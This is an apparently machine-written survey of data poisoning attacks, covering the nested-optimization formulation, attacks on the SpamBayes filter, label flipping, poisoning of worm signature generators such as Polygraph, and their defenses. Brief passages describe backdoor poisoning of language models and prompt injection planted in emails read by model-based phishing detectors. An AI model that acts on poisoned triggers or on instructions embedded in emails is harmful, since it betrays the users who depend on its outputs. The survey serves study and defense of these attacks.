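# Data Poisoning Attacks by Application Domain: Spam, Network Intrusion, Malware, Vulnerable Code, Images, Text, and Health and Finance Records

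## How poisoned training data changes a model

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine learning model's training data. The victim trains the model as usual, and it then misbehaves. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers, models of health and finance records, and large language models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which industry practitioners feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning.

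### Training and retraining

Most of the models in this literature are classifiers that learn from labeled examples. For a spam filter, these are emails labeled "spam" or "legitimate". A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to fit those labels. The loss measures the mismatch between the model's answer and the label on each example, and the algorithm tries to make the sum of the losses small. A planted email normally counts as much in that sum as a genuine one, so the parameters shift to fit it too.

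Training a model on past data makes sense only if future data will resemble it, an assumption that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, call stationarity. In practice, the assumption stops holding over time. Spammers, for example, change their wording, so owners retrain their filters on new mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied an organization that retrains periodically, such as every week, on all the mail its users receive, so anyone who can send mail to the organization can contribute training data.

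Poisoning changes a model's parameters during training, so the model can make errors on inputs that the attacker never touches. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker alters an input and leaves the model unchanged. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of printed stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign.

### Three goals

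An indiscriminate attack increases a model's errors in general. Suppose volunteers label photographs for an app that tells dogs from parrots, and some deliberately swap the labels, which is called label flipping. This shifts the model's boundary between the two animals, and the app misidentifies ordinary photographs of both.

A targeted attack changes a model's answer on one chosen input, or a small group of inputs, and leaves its other answers unchanged. Cinà and colleagues describe a company whose competitor floods a customer with junk mail containing the company's name. The customer's filter learns to associate the name with spam and sends the company's genuine offers to the spam folder.

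A backdoor attack makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger. For example, the attacker might add a yellow sticker to some training photographs of stop signs and label them as speed limit signs. The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but classifies one with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In this example, controlling the test data means putting a yellow sticker on a stop sign that the model will classify.

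Researchers use different names for the same kinds of poisoning attack. Barreno and colleagues separated "integrity" attacks, which let intrusions through, from "availability" attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Many later authors use "availability" for indiscriminate attacks and "integrity" for targeted and backdoor attacks. The junk mail example fits the later usage badly. Nelson and colleagues class such an attack as targeted but also as an availability attack, because it blocks legitimate mail. Sorting attacks by which inputs the model gets wrong is clearer.

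### The attacker's problem as two nested optimizations

The attacker controls some of the data, but the victim does the training. To choose good poison, the attacker has to anticipate what the victim's algorithm will make of it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write the indiscriminate case like this:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star})$$

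$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \mathcal{M}, \theta)$$

The lower line is the victim's ordinary training:

- $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\mathcal{M}$ for the model being trained.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the poison, and $\cup$ joins the two sets.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $\arg\min$ picks out the parameters that make it smallest. Those parameters are $\theta^{\star}$.

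The upper line belongs to the attacker:

- $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes to the poisoned examples, and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, for instance pixel changes below a certain size.
- $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of clean examples outside the training data, and $L$ is the trained model's loss on them. The attacker wants it as large as possible.

A toy example shows how an attacker chooses poison by predicting the result of the victim's training. Suppose the model is a single number that forecasts a sensor's next reading, and training picks the number with the smallest total squared error, which is the mean. Nine honest readings of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 give a forecast of 10. The attacker can add one reading between 0 and 50 and wants to move the forecast as far as possible. Adding 0 would move it to 9 and adding 50 would move it to 14, so the attacker adds 50.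 If the victim had minimized total absolute error instead, the forecast would be the median, and the same poison would have left it at 10. The effect of one bad reading in ten therefore depends on how the victim fits the model.

For a targeted attack, the upper line becomes

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star}) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star})$$

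Here $\mathcal{V}_t$ holds the inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, each paired with the answer the attacker wants. A small second term means the attack works. The first term must now be small as well, because good performance on ordinary inputs keeps the victim from noticing. In the backdoor version, the inputs in $\mathcal{V}_t$ also carry the trigger. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, still use this nested form for today's large general-purpose models and add the condition that the poison stay sufficiently similar to clean data.

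Solving the problem directly takes a lot of computation, because every change to the poison changes the outcome of training. For simple models, the attacker can calculate how $\theta^{\star}$ responds to a small change in one poisoned example. For deep neural networks, researchers approximate the victim's training with a few steps or use a shortcut. In feature collision, one such shortcut, the attacker might subtly alter a parrot photograph until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of one particular dog. The photograph still looks like a parrot and keeps its correct label, but a model fine-tuned on it tends to classify that dog as a parrot. An attack can avoid the optimization by fixing the trigger in advance, as the BadNets attack on image classifiers did.

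Indiscriminate attacks have been less successful against deep networks. Cinà and colleagues judged in 2022 that it was unclear whether such attacks could seriously damage them in practical settings, because the successful clean-label attacks assumed the attacker controlled a large fraction of the training set.

### What an attacker can do in a given domain

In the formula, the attacker can choose anything in $\Delta$. The contents of $\Delta$ depend on the domain, because domains differ in who supplies the examples, who assigns the labels, what the attacker knows, what a valid example must look like, and how often the owner retrains the model.

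Attackers can seldom edit a victim's existing database. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) describes a more practical method: supplying new data, for example through the online repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks) that collect malware for training. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish passive manipulation, where the attacker leaves corrupted data on the web for bots to harvest, from active manipulation, where the attacker sends samples straight to the collector. A victim who pays an outside firm to train the model gives up far more control, because a dishonest firm can tamper with the whole training process.

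An attacker who controls the labels can easily carry out a targeted attack by inserting several examples with the wrong label, which the model then learns. Research on targeted attacks therefore concentrates on the clean-label setting, in which the victim's process assigns the labels. NIST gives malware as a realistic case: anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other external methods determine the file's label. The spam attacks of Nelson and colleagues work under a similar restriction, since their attack emails always enter the training data labeled as spam.

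In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries, and gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without full access often trains a surrogate model on similar data, designs the poison against it and hopes that the poison also works on the real target. NIST classifies this method as a gray-box attack, while Cinà and colleagues call it a black-box transfer attack, so a paper's label doesn't reliably indicate how much its attacker knows. White-box results show the worst case, which makes them more useful for testing defenses than for estimating how likely an attack is.

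Frequent retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the model. Barreno and colleagues warned that an adversary can gradually steer a continuously trained model, and that such attacks may be hard to detect. NIST describes a case from industrial control systems, where owners retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant because the normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can get the detector to accept them, so that a later attack goes unnoticed.

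### Feature space and problem space

Many models receive only a list of numbers computed from the real object, such as a program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write this step as a function $\varphi$ that maps an object $z$ to a list of numbers $x = \varphi(z)$. The objects make up the problem space and the lists make up the feature space.

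A detector might represent a network connection as three numbers: 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total, and an average of 500 bytes per packet. An attacker working in feature space might want an average of 300 and change only that number, giving 10, 5,000 and 300. No real connection has those features, because 5,000 divided by 10 is 500. To reach 300 with real traffic, the attacker could send ten more packets of 100 bytes each, but this would also raise the packet count to 20 and the total to 6,000 bytes. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unwanted changes side-effect features, and they may undo the attacker's intended gain.

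Turning a list of numbers back into an object is generally difficult because many different objects can share one list, and some lists correspond to no object. Images are an exception, since the attacker can edit pixels directly and still have an image. For other domains, Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints: the changes must be technically available to the attacker and survive preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code, and the changed object must still do its job and look plausible to a human inspector. They wrote about evasion, but the same constraints apply to an attacker who submits a poisoned file or packet for training.

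According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), even the existing evasion attacks that altered real packets lacked checks on whether the altered traffic was still malicious. A poisoning result obtained by editing a table of features deserves similar caution until someone produces the traffic or program that those features describe.

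### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. It is the usual measure of the attacker's effort, but it can understate how much data the attacker adds. In one experiment by Nelson and colleagues, attack emails made up 2% of the messages but contained more than six times as many words as the entire original training set. An attack's success can also depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, which is why some studies report a count. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

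Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary test data. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A backdoor study needs both because a backdoored model can be almost as accurate as a clean one on ordinary data. Suppose a company tests two models on 1,000 ordinary photographs. The clean model gets 950 right and the backdoored one gets 948, so their clean accuracies are 95.0% and 94.8%, a gap too small to raise suspicion. A researcher who knows the trigger then adds it to 200 photographs that do not belong to the attacker's chosen class. The clean model puts 4 of them in that class and the backdoored model puts 190 there, so the attack success rates are 2% and 95%. The company cannot run this second test because it does not know the trigger. Even if five of its 1,000 test photographs contained the trigger, the backdoor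 would lower measured accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

A targeted attack on a single input is hidden in the same way, but NIST observes that routine monitoring of accuracy and similar measures usually reveals indiscriminate attacks.

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers count different inputs. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts all triggered inputs whose true class is not the target, while *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only those that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added. Success rates can also include ordinary classification errors. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), models trained on entirely clean labels classified 0.1% of triggered truck images as "deer" and 6.1% of triggered dog images as "cat". A reported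 success rate of 7% would therefore show a real effect for trucks but almost none for dogs.

### From security software to language models

Poisoning research began in computer security, with attacks in 2006 on systems that generate worm signatures and in 2008 on spam filters. These early attacks relied on tricks specific to each system. The nested optimization formulation, introduced in 2012, gave the field a common mathematical form. Cinà and colleagues date both targeted and backdoor poisoning to 2017, although the 2008 spam study already included an attack on chosen emails. BadNets also appeared in 2017, and image classifiers then became the standard test subject, partly because pixels are easy to edit. Attention has since moved to language models, which offer more places to attack. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that these models are pre-trained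 on huge text collections, then fine-tuned, then trained on human preferences, and that an attacker can poison the data at each stage.

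## Spam filters that learn from incoming mail

Spam filters are the clearest case of data poisoning because an attacker can supply training examples just by sending mail. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker writes the body of each email but not the headers (the lines recording its sender, route and format), and that the victim always trains the filter on the attack emails labeled as spam. This attack needs no labeling mistakes because the emails are spam, and an employee labeling the training mail by hand would label them the same way. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, adds that only the most sophisticated users would have any idea whether a particular junk email might damage the filter.

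Spammers often padded their mail with random words, and for years before these experiments, filter makers disagreed about whether this poisoning harmed Bayesian filters, which estimate from word counts how likely an email is to be spam. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter said that poisoning worked, while a company selling a Bayesian filter said that it had little effect.

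Graham-Cumming separated two aims that the debate had confused: getting spam delivered, and making innocent words look suspicious so that the filter blocks legitimate mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd had tried the second in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming reviewed this and other work and concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". However, two years later Nelson and colleagues used about 100 emails to make a popular filter useless.

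### How SpamBayes scores an email

They targeted SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. It sorts mail into spam, ham (legitimate mail) and "unsure". BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use much the same algorithm, although SpamAssassin combines it with other checks.

SpamBayes first splits each training email into tokens, which are mostly words. It then gives each token $w$ a raw score:

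$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

- $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set.
- $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of spam and ham emails that contain $w$.

The score compares how common the word is in spam with how common it is in ham. It is 1 for a word that appears only in spam, 0 for one that appears only in ham, and 0.5 for one equally common in both.

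A raw score based on one or two emails is unreliable, so SpamBayes pulls it toward a default value $x$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training emails that contain the word, and $s$ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose $x$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 1. A word seen in one spam email and no ham has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75. A word seen in 55 emails keeps almost exactly its raw score.

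To classify a new email $E$, SpamBayes takes the tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the rest with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w} \log f(w)\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens used, and $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, which turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. $H(E)$ is close to 1 when the tokens have high scores. $S(E)$ is the same calculation with $1-f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$, so it is close to 1 when the tokens have low scores. $I(E)$ runs from 0 to 1, and by default SpamBayes labels an email ham up to 0.15, unsure from there up to 0.9, and spam above 0.9.

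### Why rare words are the easiest to corrupt

Suppose a filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails. One word appears in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the ham emails, so its score is 5/55, or 0.09, which is good evidence that an email is legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 emails containing the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.68.

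A second word is ten times as common, appearing in 50 spam and 500 ham emails. It also starts at 0.09, but the same 101 emails raise it only to 0.23, because 500 legitimate uses are harder to outweigh than 50.

The attack also raises an email's total score more when its words are of the rarer kind. Ignoring smoothing, an email with three significant words that each score 0.09 before the attack has a total of 0.01 and is clearly ham. The attack raises that total to 0.78 if the words are of the rarer kind, which makes the email unsure, but only to 0.11 if they are of the more common kind, which leaves it as ham.

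Words new to the filter are the most vulnerable. The name of a new project, for example, might appear in none of the training emails, so the filter ignores it. After the attack, the name has appeared in 101 spam emails and no ham, and its spam score is above 0.99.

Under this formula, poisoning with spam-labeled mail is also a poor way to get spam delivered. To lower a spam word's score, the attacker has to add spam that does not contain it, so that the word appears in a smaller share of spam. A word in 500 of the 5,000 spam emails and 5 of the ham emails scores 0.99, and 50,000 additional spam emails without it would lower the score only to 0.90. Graham-Cumming tried this kind of attack on another Bayesian filter, sending it spam emails that each contained one random eight-letter word. After 341,700 of them, the filter let through 101 of 3,417 real spam emails. Deleting rarely seen words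 from the filter's database would have defeated the attack.

### The dictionary attack

In a dictionary attack, the attacker doesn't know what the victim's mail contains, so they send emails containing as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues show that this is the best strategy for an attacker with so little information. Adding a word to an attack email never changes the score of a different word, and raising a word's score never lowers an email's total, so extra words cannot hurt the attack. The attacker can therefore solve the nested optimization problem for SpamBayes without a search, by including every word the victim might receive.

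The experiments used a corpus of 92,189 emails that the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) released in 2005. Its legitimate mail comes largely from the energy company Enron. The researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of the emails, half of them spam, and added attack emails. They built these from either an English spelling dictionary with 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups.

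With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of ham (legitimate mail). The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings found in real mail. A hypothetical attacker who could include every possible token quickly drove almost all ham into the spam folder. According to Barreno, neither the size of the training set nor its proportion of spam made much difference.

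The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. Judging by the token counts at 2%, the 101 emails held more than three times as many tokens as the original training set. A filter owner who checked message length would notice emails of 90,000 words. Nelson and colleagues say an attacker could adjust the emails to get around such checks, but they did not test how much damage shorter emails would do. Their experiment shows that the learning algorithm is fragile, but not how easily an attacker could exploit this if the filter owner limited the length of training mail.

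### The focused attack

A focused attack blocks one particular email or type of email. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. The scores of these rare, informative words change the most, and the attack emails can be short.

The attacker has to guess what the target email, such as a bid, will say. To simulate this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word correctly. They then added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. (They describe the 300 as 16% of the original inbox, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. Partial guesses are enough because the scores of the guessed words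 rise steeply while the scores of the others fall only slightly.

The success rate varied a lot between experiments. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, used smaller inboxes of about 1,000 emails, 1% of them attack emails. When the attacker guessed half the words, the filter classified 94% of the targets as spam or unsure. Each experiment covered only a few dozen targets, so the finding that more knowledge makes the attack stronger is more reliable than any single percentage.

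### Testing each email before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defense called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much training on each new email harms the filter's accuracy. The filter's owner trains one small filter without the email and another with it, then compares how well the two classify a set of emails whose labels are known. If the second filter makes substantially more errors, the owner leaves the email out of the training set.

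In the first trial, the small filters learned from 20 emails and classified 50. Adding a dictionary attack email lowered the number of correctly classified ham emails by at least 6.8 on average, while an ordinary spam email lowered it by at most 4.4. A simple cutoff between the two caught every attack email without rejecting any non-attack emails.

Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test, in which they set the cutoff from the normal variation among a sample of the owner's existing mail. RONI again rejected every dictionary attack email. Under the Usenet attack, the filter classified 47% of ham correctly without RONI and 95% with it. RONI catches dictionary attacks easily because their words appear in nearly all mail, including the emails the owner uses for the test.

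A focused attack tries to make the filter misclassify a particular legitimate email that has not arrived yet. The test emails RONI uses may share few words with that target, so an attack email can look harmless. RONI rejected only 7% of focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The table shows how many targets the filter still classified as ham.

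| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets classified as ham, no defense | Targets classified as ham, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It rejected about 3% of normal mail, and the filter's accuracy on ham fell from 97% to 95%, although the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%. Training took about 100 times as long in an unoptimized version. Barreno and colleagues worry that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, since these can resemble legitimate mail more than they resemble old spam. The filter would then be slower to learn to recognize new spam, which is the purpose of retraining.

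The second defense in the 2008 paper, the dynamic threshold, leaves the attack emails in the training set. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so spam may still score higher than ham. The owner trains the filter on half the mail, scores the other half, and uses those scores to set the two cutoffs. For each possible cutoff $t$, the owner counts the spam emails below $t$ and the ham emails above it, then divides the spam count by the sum of the two counts. The owner puts the lower cutoff where this ratio is 5% and the upper one where it is 95%, or uses 10% and 90% instead.

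With these cutoffs, the filter never classified ham as spam under a dictionary attack. But it labeled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the inbox. A user would then have to sort through the spam by hand, so the attacker would still achieve one aim, which was to make people see spam.

A naive Bayes filter describes all spam with a single set of word frequencies, which attack emails distort. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes Spam Filters* (Miller and colleagues, 2018) allows two sets, so that the attack emails can be modeled separately and the frequencies for ordinary spam stay nearly intact. The paper reports promising results on the same TREC corpus, even for weak attacks.

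### Attackers who can change the labels

An attacker who can get mail into the training set as ham can do more, including getting spam delivered. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a planned spam message, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker first sends a harmless message that uses the same words in a different order. A filter that only counts words treats the two messages the same, so if it has learned the harmless one as ham, it may let the spam through.

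Large email services let users correct the filter, which gives attackers a direct way to change labels. Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account from Google's anti-abuse work, that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four such large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is rare evidence of attempted poisoning outside the laboratory, but Bursztein gives no figures for how far any attempt shifted the classifier.

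Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, simulated an attack on a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an email by a learned weight and adds up the results. The attacker tests each training label separately by flipping it, retraining the model and measuring the error on separate data. The attacker keeps the most harmful flip, then searches for the next one. On Spambase, a standard collection of emails represented by word frequencies and similar features, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classifier's error by 4.5.

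This simulation is close to a worst case because the attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and the training set had only 100 emails. Finding 20 labels to flip required training the model 1,810 times, which takes little computation with 100 emails but a lot at the scale of a large email service. Spammers who press "not spam" can also relabel only the mail they receive, whereas the simulated attacker could flip any label. Researchers have lowered the accuracy of decision trees and neural networks, not just linear filters, by flipping labels in spam datasets.

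Paudice and colleagues could largely undo the damage from flipped labels by comparing each email with its nearest neighbors, the training emails with the most similar features. If most of the neighbors had the other label, the defense changed the email's label to match. With 20% of labels flipped, the repaired classifier did about as well on Spambase as one trained on clean data. The method works because the most damaging flips are usually to emails that are obviously spam or obviously ham, so their wrong labels stand out among their neighbors. An attacker who chose less obvious emails would do less damage per flip but would be harder to detect. Paudice and colleagues left that case for future work.

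Google's countermeasures suit a service with many users. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data, comparing each newly trained classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic before release, and requiring the new classifier to pass a test on a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content. The golden dataset test resembles RONI, except that it tests the whole retrained model instead of each email. It would probably have the same weakness against a focused attack, because the dataset is unlikely to contain the one email that the attacker wants to block. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker who skews one classifier may not change where an email ends up.

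### Filters built on language models

Newer filters often use neural language models, which take word order and context into account. Few studies have poisoned them. One exception is *SpamDam* (2024), a project on detecting spam text messages, which kept the poisoning rate below 5%, a level its developers considered practical. Indiscriminate attacks lowered the share of spam caught by at most 1.6 percentage points and almost never caused extra false alarms. But a variant of the backdoor attack, which the developers call a reverse backdoor, was effective and stealthy. A filter that resists indiscriminate poisoning may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker with a narrower aim, and the same concern applies to backdoors in other text classifiers.

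Some research that uses the word "poisoning" tests filters on messages unlike their training data. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), Tang and Li trained filters based on the small language models GPT-2 and BERT on one collection of messages and tested them on another, which they call a simulated data poisoning attack. The GPT-2 filter was 99% accurate on LingSpam, a collection of mail from a linguistics mailing list, but only 78% accurate on Enron mail. A BERT filter trained on Enron mail classified just 31% of text messages correctly, mostly because it mistook legitimate messages for spam. Nobody had planted anything in the training data, so these large failures show what happens when future mail doesn't resemble past mail, which can occur without an attacker.

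Tang and Li also tested an evasion attack, inserting "magic words" typical of legitimate mail into spam that the trained filters had to classify. When the words were at the start of an email, every filter missed 100% of the spam. At the end of an Enron email they had little effect, and the filters missed between 1% and 5% of spam. Tang and Li attribute the difference to the way language models use earlier text as context. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the filters read only the first 32 tokens of each email. Words at the start would use up much of that space and push out the spam itself, while words at the end of a longer email would never reach the model.

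Other recent studies also test evasion. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six deep learning filters by changing characters, words and sentences, and by adding AI-written paragraphs. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested altered spam on messaging apps and filtering services that people use, as well as on publicly available models. Every system missed more than 5% of unaltered spam, and all were vulnerable to the altered messages.

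Evasion matters to poisoning because owners usually respond to it by retraining the filter on the new spam. Salman and colleagues found that such training protected filters well against similar alterations but much less against different ones, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Owners therefore have to retrain repeatedly, which leaves the filter open to poisoning.

A filter owner can avoid poisoning through incoming mail by using a general-purpose language model that does not learn from the inbox. A sender cannot change such a model's parameters unless someone later trains it on the sender's mail. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on identifying phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing information such as passwords, and found the models more than 90% accurate. But a sender can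 still try to manipulate the model through the email itself, and the paper found weaknesses to rewording, other languages, and prompt injection, in which the email contains instructions addressed to the model.

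## Worm signatures and traffic anomaly detectors

Unlike spam filters, which learn from labels that people supply, some network defenses learn without a human labeler. Signature generators collect suspicious traffic and infer rules for blocking similar traffic, while anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic differs from it. In both cases, an attacker can supply training data just by sending traffic.

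### How signature generators infer blocking rules

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer by exploiting a software flaw. Firewalls can stop a known worm by blocking traffic that contains its signature, a pattern of bytes found in every copy. Analysts used to write signatures by hand, which took hours or longer. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) cites simulations in which patching had to begin before a worm reached 5% of vulnerable machines to keep it from eventually infecting more than half of them.

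The Autograph system first selects suspicious traffic. Many worms look for victims by trying random addresses, so Autograph treats an outside machine as a scanner once it has failed to connect to more than a set number of internal addresses. Whatever the scanner sends over later successful connections goes into a suspicious pool. Autograph cuts this traffic into blocks and counts how many connections contain each one. The most common block becomes a signature. Autograph then sets aside the connections that contain it and repeats the count on the rest, until the signatures cover a chosen share of the pool. An administrator can also supply a blacklist of strings, such as ordinary web requests, that must not become signatures.

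Kim and Karp tested Autograph on 24 hours of web traffic at a research laboratory. About 5% of the connections in the suspicious pool were innocent. When the signatures covered between 90% and 94.8% of the pool, they matched every worm connection in the traffic and no innocent ones. The innocent connections had little in common, so their blocks were at the bottom of the ranking. An attacker can move such blocks up the ranking by sending many similar non-worm connections.

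Some worms scramble most of their content in each new copy, so the copies share no long block. They still need certain short strings to exploit the flaw they target. *Polygraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, combines several of these strings, called tokens, into one of three types of signature. A conjunction signature blocks traffic that contains all the tokens, and a token-subsequence signature also requires them to be in a particular order. A Bayes signature scores tokens much as SpamBayes scores words, by comparing suspicious traffic with innocent traffic, and blocks a connection if its total score exceeds a threshold.

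### Making the signatures miss the worm

In 2006, a year after publishing Polygraph, Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* how to defeat it. They assumed that the suspicious pool contained only real worm traffic, so every label was correct. Their attacks add useless tokens to the worm.

In the "dropped red herring" attack, every copy of the worm initially contains, say, 400 unnecessary tokens. Polygraph's conjunction signature then requires all 400. The attacker removes one token, and the signature misses all new copies until Polygraph captures one of them and updates the signature. The attacker then removes another token, and so on.

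A randomized version doesn't require the attacker to know when the signature changes. Each copy includes each of $\alpha$ unnecessary tokens with probability $p$. After Polygraph has seen $s$ copies, the expected share of new copies that it misses is

$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^s}$$

The exponent $\alpha p^s$ is the expected number of unnecessary tokens that appear by chance in all $s$ copies and so enter the signature. A new copy matches only if it contains all of them. With 400 tokens and $p = 0.995$, about 242 enter the signature after 100 copies. A new copy contains all 242 only 30% of the time, so Polygraph misses 70% of new copies. Hamsa, a rival system, would miss only 5% under the same attack, because it stops adding tokens to a signature once its false positive rate is low enough.

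Newsome and colleagues modeled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines while Polygraph monitored 1,000 addresses. Between one captured copy and the next, the worm could infect about 0.1% of the remaining machines. Polygraph needed five copies to produce a correct signature for an ordinary scrambling worm, and by then the worm had infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. The dropped red herring attack raised the number of copies needed to 400, and the worm infected 330,000 machines, or 33%, before Polygraph had collected them. The model favored the defender by assuming that new signatures reached every firewall instantly.

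Red herrings don't work against Bayes signatures, because Polygraph sets the threshold using legitimate traffic, which doesn't contain them. The attacker can instead use tokens that appear together in a small share of legitimate traffic. Suppose ten such tokens all appear in the same 5% of legitimate requests, and each worm copy contains a random three of them. Each token is six times as common in worm traffic (30%) as in legitimate traffic (5%). Polygraph multiplies these ratios, so a legitimate request with all ten scores $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. If the worm's essential tokens appear in one in 10,000 legitimate requests, a worm copy scores $6^3 \times 10{,}000$, or about 2 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks that 5% of legitimate requests, however many copies of the worm Polygraph collects.

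*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack that puts fake worm traffic into the pool of suspicious traffic. Each time the worm contacts a machine, it also sends a harmless connection that resembles the worm but lacks the tokens needed for the exploit. A system that judges traffic by its source or general appearance puts both connections in the pool.

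Polygraph groups similar connections before it looks for common tokens, to limit the effect of irrelevant traffic. To defeat this, the attacker puts the same random strings in each worm copy and the fake connection that accompanies it. Polygraph then tends to pair each copy with its own fake instead of with other copies, and the resulting signature contains random strings that no future copy will have. The fakes also contain overlapping fragments of a string common in legitimate traffic, such as a browser name. A legitimate request with the whole string matches all the fragments, so it gets a very high Bayes score.

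Polygraph's developers had reported that it tolerated a pool with 80% irrelevant traffic. Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version of the system, since the original was not public, and found that 50% was often enough to defeat it if they designed the traffic to mislead. In one test, the best Bayes signature that still caught the worm blocked 11.7% of innocent connections. With one fake per worm connection, the attack defeated all three types of signature in 44% of trials using one pair of browser-related strings and in 20% using another. With two fakes per worm connection, the rates rose to 62% and 85%. The pools in these trials held only five worm connections, so a 50% poisoning rate required five fakes.

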